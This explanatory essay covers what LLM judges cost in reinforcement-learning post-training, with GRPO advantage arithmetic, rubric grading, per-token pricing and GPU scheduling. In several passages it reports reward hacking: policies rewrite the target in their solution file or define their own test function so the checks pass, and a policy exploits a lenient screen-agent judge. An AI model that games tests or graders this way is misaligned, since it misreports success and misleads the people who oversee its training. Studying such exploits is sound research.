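# Paying for the judge in large-scale reinforcement learning, and what cheaper grading lets a model exploit

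## How a judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a prompt, a grader gives the answer a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned language from a large body of text, to teach the model to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems, write working code or carry out long tasks with software tools. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and they call its complete output on one prompt a rollout. A rollout can be a single sentence or a long session of editing files and running commands.

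A short program can compute the reward for some tasks, but not for a medical answer or a research report. The best grader available for those is usually a second large language model, called a judge, which is expensive to run on every rollout. Trainers who cannot afford that use a cheaper grader that makes more mistakes. It is an open question whether small grading budgets systematically produce mistakes that the model learns to exploit during training. The answer depends partly on how a reward changes the model.

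### One training step

Many recent experiments on grading use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The trainer samples several rollouts from the policy for the same prompt. They differ because the policy picks each token (a word or piece of a word) with some randomness. The grader scores every rollout, and the trainer computes each one's advantage, which measures how far its score is above or below the group's average. The trainer then applies that advantage to every token in the rollout, making the tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative, with larger changes for larger advantages. The updated policy writes the next batch of rollouts.

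The centered advantage is the rollout's reward r minus the group's mean reward m:

A = r − m

The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation s, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary:

A = (r − m) / s

If one rollout in a group of four passes and earns 1 while the other three fail and earn 0, the mean is 0.25, and the centered advantages are +0.75 for the pass and −0.25 for each failure. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.75. Dividing by three, one less than the group size, gives 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing the centered advantages by the standard deviation gives +1.5 for the pass and −0.5 for each failure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this convention in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, divide the sum of squares by four instead of three,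 which changes the results to +1.73 and −0.58 but keeps their signs.

| Rollouts that pass | Centered advantage of a pass | Centered advantage of a failure | Divided advantage of a pass | Divided advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 of 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.87 | −0.87 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| None or all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

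A passing rollout gets a large positive update when the others in its group fail and a small one when most of them pass too. When all four rollouts get the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing to the update, even though the grader has scored every rollout. Bay and Yearick calculated from recorded solve rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. Grading errors affect the update only when they differ between rollouts in a group, since adding 0.2 to all four rewards leaves each advantage unchanged.

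Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. One coding environment that Li and colleagues use gives 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for a well-formed failure. If one of four rollouts passes and the other three are well-formed failures, the pass still comes out at +1.5, as it would with rewards of 1 and 0. The division also gives more weight to groups in which most rollouts pass or most fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this as a bias toward questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy, and proposed dropping the division. Bay and Yearick calculated that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the update from one prompt is proportional to the standard deviation if the trainer divides and to the variance if it does not. Other things equal, a group with one pass in four moves the model 87% as far as an evenly split group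 if the trainer divides, and 75% as far if it does not.

GRPO saves memory and computation by removing the value model, a second network about the same size as the policy that earlier methods used to estimate how good an average rollout would be. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, which requires several graded rollouts for every prompt. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 per question. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than older methods because a sample's advantage has meaning only relative to the other samples. Each sample needs a grade, so the price of grading matters more with GRPO.

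### Programs, reward models and judges

The simplest grader is a program that runs unit tests on code or compares a final number with the known answer. Its results are repeatable, but it needs a reference answer or a specification to check against. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that many such checkers score only the end of a long chain of reasoning, so the steps in between get no feedback.

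A learned reward model is a neural network that takes in the prompt and the rollout and outputs one number in a single pass, without writing any text. Trainers usually fit it to human comparisons of two outputs. The standard objective treats the difference between the two scores as the log-odds that a person prefers the first output, so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. The model can score answers to questions that have no reference answer. Its scores become less reliable when the questions or the format of the answers drift away from its training data, and training a policy causes this drift.

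A judge is a language model that reads the rollout and writes a verdict, often giving its reasons first. It can work from a prompt alone, without extra training. Wolfe reports in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, that asking for an explanation before the score makes the score more accurate. He also notes that judges tend to favor longer answers and their own answers, and that they grade poorly on problems they cannot solve. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues found that, in some reasoning tasks, these judges typically beat reward models that output a single number and are built on the same base model. The judges take longer than the reward models to return a score.

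A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. This fixes what counts before grading, whereas a judge that gives one overall mark decides that itself. Suppose the prompt asks whether someone on the blood thinner warfarin can take ibuprofen for a headache. The rubric might give 5 points for warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, 3 for suggesting a different painkiller to discuss with a doctor, and 2 for naming signs of bleeding to watch for. A rollout that includes the warning and the signs but no alternative gets a reward of (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

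Some rubrics also list faults, which have negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which a rollout that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight. Suppose the rubric above also had a fault of −2 for advising the patient to stop taking warfarin. The same rollout would score 9/12 = 0.75 if it left that advice out and 7/12 = 0.58 if it included it.

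Wolfe describes two ways to grade with a rubric. The judge can check each criterion separately, and a formula then adds up the weights, or it can consider the whole list at once and return one score. The first method lets the trainer control each weight, but the weights need tuning. In one early and influential set-up he describes, each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, and a language model wrote the rubrics too.

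### What a wrong grade does

The proxy reward is the reward the policy trains on. The reference reward is what a stronger grader gives the same rollouts, and researchers often compute it only to monitor training. A growing gap between the two is the usual warning that the policy is exploiting the proxy grader. Mahmoud and colleagues took their reference from a panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and applied the same rubrics to both rewards so that any gap came from the grader. They treat the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth. Its members matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another, and if a rubric omits a fault, neither reward reflects it.

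A false positive is a bad rollout that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a good rollout that it rejects. With a rubric, the same terms apply to a single criterion that the judge wrongly marks as met or not met. In the warfarin example, one false positive on the missing alternative would raise the reward from 0.7 to 1.

Suppose one rollout in the group of four is good and three are bad, and the weak grader accepts the good one and one of the bad ones. The rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0. The bad rollout's centered advantage rises from −0.25 to +0.5 and the good one's falls from +0.75 to +0.5, so the step pushes the policy equally hard toward both. If the grader instead rejects all four, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If two rollouts were good and the grader wrongly rejected one, that one would get an advantage of −0.25, and training would steer the policy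 away from a correct answer. Both kinds of error do harm, but wrong acceptances can compound. Training makes rollouts like the accepted bad one more likely in the next batch, where they earn reward again if the grader accepts them too.

Overoptimization means training against a proxy past the point where the reference reward still tracks it. Reward hacking means the proxy reward rises while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. The terms overlap, and Li and colleagues use "hack" more narrowly for any single rollout that passes a cheap check but fails a stronger one, which is a false positive. In one of their environments, the policy must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, and it learns to change the target in its own solution file so that the test passes. In another, a policy asked to solve programming problems defines its own test function,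 which the grader then runs. Both graders are programs, so a policy can exploit even a deterministic check.

### From human raters to judges

Graders were too expensive to use on every output even before language models served as judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players using only people's opinions of their behavior, without a built-in score. Having a person rate everything the policy did would have been "prohibitively expensive", since such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a neural network to predict the choice. The policy then learned from the network's predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, and each experiment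 with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

Two features of that experiment reappear in later work on judges. The team kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained, and found that this prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the predictor. The team also trained several predictors and showed people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. This selection method was less successful, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

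OpenAI applied the approach to language models with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Reinforcement learning then ran for 256,000 rollouts, all scored by the reward model. The policies had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored all three, so the largest policy was about 29 times the size of its grader.

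Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted the contractors' preferences better, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model. Using models of that size for both jobs would also have greatly increased the computation. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies. In a test of how well reward models generalize to new people, they predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a better score may not have been possible. To limit overoptimization of the reward model, the team also added a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from its starting point.

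Grading with programs eased that worry. Wolfe explains that reward models respond to surface features such as length and formatting, which a policy can learn to supply, whereas a fixed rule is harder to fool and lets trainers run reinforcement learning for longer and on more data. In their critique of GRPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that rule-based checks remove the concern about drift, so trainers can drop the penalty on drift and save the computation it requires. The rewritten targets and home-made test functions suggest that this claim is too strong. Still, checkable rewards drove much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding.

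Rewards based on answer keys left out most of what people ask language models to do, including medical advice, scientific explanation and long-form writing, and gains in these areas have been less even. Trainers could have returned to reward models, but a preference label combines every aspect of quality into one choice, and changing the criteria means collecting new comparisons. With a judge and a rubric, the trainer can edit the rubric instead. Stronger judges are harder to exploit, but trainers often choose a judge based on price. The early rubric experiments that Wolfe describes used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, as the judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite cost as one reason weak graders remain common.

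## What it costs to grade every rollout

Providers of commercial language models charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. When such a model serves as the judge, the bill for one training step is the number of requests multiplied by the cost of a request:

cost per step = P × G × K × m × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out)

P is the number of prompts in the step, G the number of rollouts per prompt, K the number of criteria the judge marks in separate requests, and m the number of times it repeats each verdict. For each request, the judge reads t_in tokens at price p_in and writes t_out tokens at price p_out. A trainer who runs an open model on rented hardware pays by the hour instead, but the number of hours grows with the same quantities.

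### A medical run at three prices

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in the formula. The team used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on medical questions. Each step had 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 256 rollouts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged them, with a separate request for every criterion. A step took 7,716 requests on average, about 30 per rollout, and the judge read an estimated 11.1 million tokens, about 1,440 per request. Every request repeated the question and the answer, so the judge read each answer about 30 times.

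If the judge costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, reading costs $44.40 a step. Writing 100 tokens per request adds $15.43, for a total of about $60. The ordinary GRPO run did best on its validation prompts at step 120, and grading up to that point would cost about $7,200. A judge that reasons for 1,000 tokens before each verdict would cost about $199 a step, or $23,800 for the 120 steps.

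The team limited the cost by turning off GPT-5.5's reasoning and asking for a one-word verdict, which took six tokens per request. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, since the judge cannot write out an explanation before its verdict.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two lower price levels. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, costs $0.25 and $2 per million tokens, and renting an open model with about 9 billion parameters costs $0.04 and $0.20. The table applies all three price levels to the 120 medical steps.

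| Price per million tokens, read / written | 6 tokens written per request | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 / $20 (assumed, strong judge) | $5,400 | $7,200 | $23,800 |
| $0.25 / $2 (GPT-5-mini) | $340 | $520 | $2,200 |
| $0.04 / $0.20 (open model, 9 billion parameters) | $54 | $72 | $240 |

The open model does the same amount of grading for a hundredth of the price. The length of the verdict also affects the cost, but GPT-5-mini writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning per criterion still costs less than half as much as the strong judge answering in one word.

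Estimating the bill from a typical request will often give too low a figure. In one step that Yazdani and colleagues measured on science questions, the median request had 1,216 input tokens, but a few very long requests raised the mean to 3,800, and the bill depends on the mean. The team also used the judge to score 500 validation prompts every five training steps. With one rollout per prompt and 30 criteria per rubric, each validation round takes about 15,000 requests, or an average of 3,000 per training step.

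### What more criteria and repeats buy

Increasing K or m reduces random error, by an amount that Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance τ², the variance of the total reward is τ² / M, where M is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the warfarin rubric with weights 5, 3 and 2, M is 100 / 38, or about 2.6, compared with 3 if the weights were equal. Averaging m independent repeats of every verdict also divides the variance by m.

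Repeated grading does not average out errors that the judge makes every time, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Repeats also help little when the judge is already consistent. When Yazdani and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for three verdicts on the same criterion and answer, single verdicts differed from the consensus 1.27% of the time. Using three verdicts throughout that run would have tripled the bill and removed very little noise.

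Trainers can also save money by putting several judgments into one request, so that the judge reads the answer once. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that batching generally makes the judgments worse and less useful for training.

### Fewer rollouts for the same budget

Money spent on grading cannot pay for training data. If a rollout costs g to generate and j to grade, a budget B buys

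n = B / (g + j)

rollouts. When grading is free, n is B / g. When the judge costs as much as the policy, j equals g and the budget buys half as many.

In the medical run, grading can cost almost six times as much as the hardware. Each step took 2,274 seconds on eight A100 GPUs, or about five GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $10 per step, or 4 cents per rollout if g covers everything except the judge's fees. Grading costs 23 cents per rollout at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with 100 output tokens per request. At those prices, a budget of $8,400 covers about 31,000 rollouts. The same budget covers 149,000 at GPT-5-mini's price, 201,000 at the open model's price, and 213,000 if grading is free.

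On the same budget, switching from the strong judge to GPT-5-mini buys almost five times as much data. Switching again to a smaller judge (the third row of the table), which costs about a seventh as much as GPT-5-mini, adds only 35% more data because generation and training already take most of the money. The smaller judge also makes more mistakes, so there is much less reason to make the second switch.

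Grading also takes time. In the median medical step, judging took 1,451 seconds and generation took 460. Without judging, the step would have taken about 820 seconds, so the same hardware could have completed almost three times as many steps in the same time. Bhattarai and colleagues report the same bottleneck. Each of their steps had 64 prompts with 32 rollouts each, and the 2,048 judge calls "dominate wall-clock time" even though 32 workers sent them in parallel.

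Three other teams measured how many hours the judge added to training. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 116.8 billion parameters. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs with the judge and 8.8 hours on four GPUs without it. The team calls this increase of about 33% in running time manageable. With the extra GPU, GPU-hours, which a trainer pays for, rose 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5.

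*DecomposeRL* (2026) describes a system that checks factual claims. A run with a 32-billion-parameter judge took 240 GPU-hours. Replacing that judge with eight 400-million-parameter judges cut this to 48 GPU-hours, plus about 24 GPU-hours to train the small judges once. Average accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8%, and by about one point on each of two benchmarks from outside the training domain. The GPU-hours used for one run with the large judge would be enough to train the small judges and do four runs with them.

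*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts with a probe, a small classifier that predicts verdicts from the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The probe used 2.33 hours of computation, compared with 24.98 for the larger judge, and the policy trained with it scored higher on science questions (0.643 compared with 0.594). The probe may have had an advantage because it was trained on verdicts from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model that also scored the finished policies. Those 3,766 training verdicts cost about $2.43.

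### Why a bad judge is easy to miss

A trainer can easily see what a judge costs and how many more rollouts a cheaper one would allow, but not how many of its grades are wrong. The training curve plots the proxy reward, which rises whether the answers improve or the policy finds answers that the judge overrates. To tell the two apart, the trainer has to pay for a second grader or test the policy with a different evaluation.

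Wan and colleagues used several judges to train the same 8-billion-parameter model to operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. They also graded every rollout with the test environment's own rules. With a judge called CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points over 75 steps according to the judge, but by only 5.1 according to the rules. With SeekJudge, the team's own judge, the two rates rose by 13.7 and 9.5 points. On test tasks, policies trained with CUAJudge succeeded 25.1% of the time on average, compared with 31.6% for SeekJudge and 30.2% for policies trained on the rules themselves, so a trainer who saw only the judges' pass rates would have preferred the worse judge.

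The rules also make mistakes, which may explain part of the difference between the curves. But the gap between 30.1 and 5.1 is large, and the test results support the same conclusion.

Other teams describe the same difficulty without measuring it as closely. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write cited reports, and notes that higher reward in training did not necessarily go with better results afterwards. Bhattarai and colleagues raised their policy's score on held-out questions from 26.1% to 71.7%, and its accuracy on four outside benchmarks by 5.1 points on average. The benchmarks test different skills, so the smaller gain does not prove that the policy was exploiting the judge. But the same judge supplied the training reward and scored the held-out questions, so the team acknowledges that the held-out score cannot rule out exploitation of that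 judge.

Thinking Machines gives the same warning in *Rubric-based Grading for LLMs*, a guide for customers who train models on its platform. In the guide's addition example, the test reward rises from 0.354 to 0.994 in 60 steps, and anyone can check the sums. The reward also climbs steadily with its general chat script, but there the guide warns that "there is no guarantee that the model is actually better" and suggests that customers may need to train the grader as well.

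### Long sessions on a screen

An agent that works on a computer can take hundreds of steps, each with a new screenshot, and the judge must decide from this record whether the agent did what the user asked. One error on one screen can determine the verdict. Wan and colleagues compared what four judges cost on the same 43 sessions. CUAJudge reads many screenshots in one request. OS-Themis works through the session in several turns, carrying a growing record from one turn to the next. The most expensive was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5.

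SeekJudge divides grading among four roles, all played by one 9-billion-parameter model. For each step, one role describes how the screen changed and another identifies what the agent clicked on, producing a written timeline. A third role reads the timeline and, when it needs more evidence, asks the fourth a specific question about a single screenshot, for up to eight rounds. In the cost formula, the number of steps replaces the number of criteria. A 50-step session needs about 100 requests before the judge begins to weigh the evidence, but each request is short.

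SeekJudge was the cheapest of the four at every session length, and its advantage grew with the number of screenshots. Codex cost about a hundred times as much. The comparison treats rereading text that a model has already processed within a session as free. The team confirmed from logs that its own servers reuse such text, but a trainer who rents a model by the token may still have to pay something for it. CUAJudge makes only one request per session, so it doesn't benefit from this rule.

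Long sessions can also exceed what a judge can read at once. At 52 screenshots, the largest single request was about 12,000 tokens for SeekJudge, 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge. If these trends continue, CUAJudge would fill a 128,000-token context window at about 90 screenshots, OS-Themis at about 160 and SeekJudge at about 700. Beyond those lengths, spending more does not help unless the trainer redesigns the judge or uses a model with a larger window.

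Judges can fail well before the window is full. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues chose sessions that could be graded from a single screenshot and always showed the judge that screenshot. When they added other screenshots from the same session, the judge, CUAJudge running on an 8-billion-parameter model, became more likely to accept sessions that had failed. Its precision, the share of accepted sessions that had really succeeded, dropped from 56% to 45%. Adding the same number of tokens as noise images did not have this effect, so the problem was the content of the extra screenshots rather than the length alone. With this kind of judge, longer sessions cost more to grade and produce more false positives.

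SeekJudge's low price does not include the cost of making it. Larger models first graded about 11,000 sessions to provide examples, and supervised training then took 328 GPU-hours (41 hours on eight GPUs). Training each policy took about 190 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on eight GPUs of a different type, so a trainer needs several runs to recover the expense of making the judge. SeekJudge was also less strict than Codex, the more expensive judge. On a benchmark of difficult sessions with human labels, 68.6% of the sessions SeekJudge accepted were real successes, compared with 87.2% for Codex.

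Grading also slows each round of interaction. When SeekJudge began grading only after a session had ended, each round took 58.5 seconds, including 18.3 seconds of overhead, mostly spent waiting for the judge. Writing the session's timeline while the agent was still working cut the overhead to 7.9 seconds.

### Judges in published runs

Most of these teams name their judge, but its size relative to the policy is harder to establish because OpenAI and Google do not publish parameter counts for their commercial models.

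| Run | Policy size (parameters) | Judge | Judge size (parameters) | How the judge grades a rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazdani and colleagues | 2, 4 and 8 billion | GPT-5.5, reasoning off | not published | one request per criterion |
| *DR Tulu* | 8 billion | GPT-4.1-mini | not published | one request per criterion |
| *RubricEM* | 8 billion | Gemini-3-flash | not published | one request for the whole rollout |
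| Bhattarai and colleagues | 8 billion | GPT-OSS-20B | about 20 billion | one request for the whole rollout |
| Wan and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | SeekJudge-9B | about 9 billion | several requests per step |

OpenAI's InstructGPT used a grader far smaller than its largest policy. Where the size is public, the judge in these runs is larger than the policy or about the same size. But all the policies are small, and a judge of 20 billion parameters would also be small next to the models that leading companies train. Parameter count is also an unreliable guide to price. GPT-OSS-120B has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and it fits on one H100, a high-end GPU.

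Researchers report less about what their judges cost than about the judges themselves. *DR Tulu* gives 27,000 GPU-hours for its final training run, which excludes grading because GPT-4.1-mini runs on OpenAI's machines. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, trained a similar research agent and estimate that their judge fees were 60 to 70% below those of *DR Tulu*. They sent one request per rollout to score all four stages of the work, from planning to the final answer. The percentage is useful for comparing the two designs but not for setting a budget. The guide from Thinking Machines does not price its grader either, but its grader answers one question per rubric item, so the bill grows with the length of the rubric.

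Writing the rubrics can be a one-time or a recurring cost. Bhattarai and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write theirs before training and graded with the smaller model, so they paid for the larger model once. *DR Tulu* kept revising its rubrics with GPT-4.1 during training, and *RubricEM* makes one extra request per question at every step to write new criteria. This recurring cost adds a term to the formula, P times the cost of writing a rubric.

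### Cheaper tokens and longer work

Token prices have fallen quickly, so a trainer could reasonably expect the cost of grading to stop being a problem. At a tenth of the assumed price, the strong judge would grade the medical run for about $720. Some good judges are already cheap, as the run with GPT-OSS-120B shows, and a weak judge may be enough. *DR Tulu* replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the open model its policy started from. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

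That is good evidence that a policy can learn something from a small judge, but weaker evidence that using one is safe, since 1,000 steps may be too few for the policy to find what the judge misses. The experiment also changed both the judge and the rubric writer, so it does not isolate the effect of the grading.

Falling prices do less for the trade-off between grading and rollouts than for the bill. Suppose the judge reads a rollout R times, and ignore the prompt, the verdict and the cost of updating the policy. Grading then costs

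j / g = R × (judge's price for reading) / (policy's price for writing)

times as much as generation. The length of the rollout cancels out, and so does any price cut that applies to both models. If the policy and the judge are the same open model at $0.04 and $0.20 per million tokens, reading costs a fifth as much as writing, and grading catches up with generation after five readings. Thirty readings cost six times as much as the rollout. If the judge costs $4 per million tokens read, a single reading costs 20 times as much as the rollout. Only a fall in the judge's price relative to the policy's changes these ratios.

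*DR Tulu* reports that its finished model costs about $0.0018 to answer a question, including searches. At GPT-5-mini's price, that would pay for reading 7,200 tokens, so even a cheap judge can cost more than the answer if it reads a long report several times. The judge's share of the cost of a training rollout is smaller than this suggests, because that cost also includes updating the policy.

Longer reasoning can cancel out a price cut. If the strong judge wrote 10,000 tokens before each medical verdict, a step would cost about $1,590. At a tenth of the price, it would still cost $159, more than twice the $60 for a judge that writes 100 tokens at the original price. A judge is most likely to need the extra reasoning on hard questions, where a cheap verdict is also most likely to be wrong.

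Longer rollouts also raise the cost of grading. The trainer removed the medical policy's reasoning before the judge saw the rollout. The policy could write up to 32,768 tokens, and a judge that read a rollout of that length once for each of 30 criteria would read nearly a million tokens, which would cost about $4. For the screen-based agents, a single 80,000-token request costs 32 cents at the strong judge's price. Grading 256 sessions with one such request each costs $82, more than the medical step with its 7,716 requests. The agent's own inputs were smaller because the trainers gave it only the two most recent screenshots at a time.

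Programs are the other cheap, strong check. Running one costs almost nothing, but writing and maintaining it is expensive. Wan and colleagues point out that a rule for checking work done on a computer needs its own code for each application, can break when the application changes, and can contain an outdated answer. They had Codex regrade about 1,000 sessions that a rule had already graded, and the two disagreed on 71. A person who did not know which grader had given which verdict agreed with Codex on 48 of those.

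## Savings that leave the strong judge in place

A trainer can often cut the cost of grading, or the time spent waiting for grades, while keeping the same strong judge. Some methods change only where and when the judge runs, so its verdicts stay the same. Others reduce how much the judge reads or how many rollouts it grades, which can add errors.

### Putting idle GPUs to work

A trainer who runs an open model as the judge usually reserves some GPUs for it, so that it does not compete with the policy for memory. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reserving a quarter of all GPUs. It reports that a reserved GPU running a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 22.6% utilization, a measure of how busy the chip's computing units are, because finished rollouts reached the judge in small batches. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a 32-GPU cluster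 training a policy on software engineering tasks, the four GPUs that held a 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 7.4% utilization.

Running a quarter of a cluster at 22.6% utilization leaves up to 19% of its total capacity unused, and running four of 32 GPUs at 7.4% leaves up to 12% unused. The real loss is smaller, because generating text rarely keeps a GPU's computing units fully busy. In RollPacker's measurements, even the GPUs that ran the policy peaked at about 80%.

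RollPacker runs the judge on the policy's own GPUs. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service lets both models compute on one chip at the same time, which made steps up to 1.25 times as fast as sharing the chip without it. Memory is the harder constraint, because the policy needs a lot of it while it generates text. For the longest answers, RollPacker keeps at least half of the judge's weights in the server's ordinary memory and copies them to the GPU layer by layer. The verdicts stay the same, but an error in one model may harm the other under Multi-Process Service. The tests used a small judge, and one with 100 billion parameters would be much harder to fit beside the policy.

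ROLLART sends grading to a serverless platform, which adds copies of the judge when requests arrive and removes them when demand falls. The judge's weights do not change during training, so any copy can grade any rollout. In one test, Gao and colleagues ran three training jobs on 16 GPUs, eight of which only updated the policies. When four of the other eight were reserved for the judge, generating a step's rollouts took 158 seconds. Moving the judge to the platform let all eight of those GPUs generate rollouts, and the time fell to 77 seconds. Utilization rose from 6% to 88%.

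That speed-up is about what twice as many GPUs should give, and the comparison doesn't count the platform's own GPUs, which also cost money. The trainer saves money by paying for the platform's GPUs only while they grade. A trainer who rents a commercial judge by the token already has this saving. Sending a rollout over the network added 0.01 seconds on average and 2.1 seconds at most.

### Grading while the policy is still writing

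In the simplest schedule, the judge starts only after the policy has finished every rollout in the step. But most rollouts finish early. In RollPacker's measurements, three quarters were at most about 1,100 tokens long, while the longest ran to 16,000. A judge that grades each rollout as it finishes can return most of its verdicts before the longest rollout ends. Grading this way made training 1.48 times as fast for a policy with 7 billion parameters, 1.35 times for 14 billion and 1.18 times for 32 billion. The runs mixed judged questions with mathematics and code, so the judge accounts for only part of the gain.

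Overlapping two stages saves at most the duration of the shorter one. When Gao and colleagues timed a 14-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge, grading took 7% of a step, so overlapping could save no more than that. In the medical run, judging took far longer than generation, so a perfect overlap would save only the 460 seconds of generation, shortening the step from 2,274 to about 1,814 seconds, or by 20%. The GPUs would still wait more than 16 minutes for the judge.

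Overlapping grading with generation also doesn't reduce the hardware the judge needs. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, grade during generation where possible, which hides part of the judge's delay, but they still ran the judge on 16 GPUs in addition to the 16 that trained the policy. Their estimates of 672 to 1,728 GPU-hours per training run exclude the judge because the runs shared it.

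Reserving GPUs so that grading can overlap with generation can slow training down. In *StageBreaker*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained video-generating models on six GPUs, with a judge that examines many frames and reasons at length before it scores a video. In their baseline, all six GPUs generated the videos, then graded them, then updated the policy. When they instead reserved two GPUs for the judge so that it could score each video on arrival, steps ran at only 0.71 to 0.78 times the baseline's speed.

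The main reason is that four GPUs now had to do the generation and training that six had done before, which takes about 1.5 times as long. Suppose grading takes 30 of every 100 seconds in the baseline. The other 70 seconds grow to 105, so the step gets slower even if the overlap hides all the grading. If grading takes a share r of the step when every GPU takes part, and the trainer reserves a share f of the GPUs for it, the length of the step changes by a factor of at least

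(1 − r) / (1 − f)

assuming that the work speeds up in proportion to the number of GPUs. Reserving GPUs therefore pays only if r is larger than f. With grading at 7% of the step, a reservation of a quarter would make each step at least 24% longer. If the judge runs on a provider's machines, f is zero and the overlap costs the trainer no GPUs.

Peng and colleagues also found that the judge's GPUs worked for only 36% of each step, and that the policy's GPUs sat idle for 13% of it while they waited for the judge to score the whole batch. StageBreaker removes this wait by splitting the update. A rollout's contribution to the update is its advantage multiplied by a term that depends only on the rollout and the policy, so the policy's GPUs can compute that term early and multiply by the advantage when the scores arrive. GRPO limits how far one update can move the policy, and the limit works differently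 for positive and negative advantages, so StageBreaker prepares a version of the term for each sign and uses the one that applies.

The system also removes a duplicated computation and gives the judge's GPUs part of the generation and training work. Together, these changes made steps 1.19 to 1.32 times as fast as the baseline, with mathematically identical updates. Keeping two versions for each video took little memory because the team trained only a small set of added weights. Updating every weight of a large model would take far more memory.

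Grading by running programs can also delay a training step. In RollPacker's coding runs, about 5% of prompts hit the 30-second limit for running a solution's tests, and grading grew to nearly 22% of training time. The system now stops a test after 1.5 times the longest run of any correct solution so far, with a minimum of 2 seconds and a maximum of 30. Generation and grading together became 1.6 times as fast on average. But a correct solution can earn zero if it runs much longer than earlier correct ones.

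### Reading each answer fewer times

The trainer can put the criterion last in each request, so that all 30 or so requests about an answer open with the same instructions, question and answer. Suppose that this shared opening made up 1,300 of the 1,440 tokens in a typical request from the medical run. If the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for an opening it has recently processed, a step costs about $25 at the strong judge's prices with 100-token verdicts, compared with $60 at full price. The first request has to go out slightly ahead of the others, or the provider will have nothing stored to reuse.

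Putting all 30 criteria into one request would lower the cost to about $21, mostly for the verdicts, which the judge still has to write. Reusing the stored text gets most of that saving while the judge still decides each criterion separately. Batching the criteria saves another $4, but *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that it generally makes the judgments worse.

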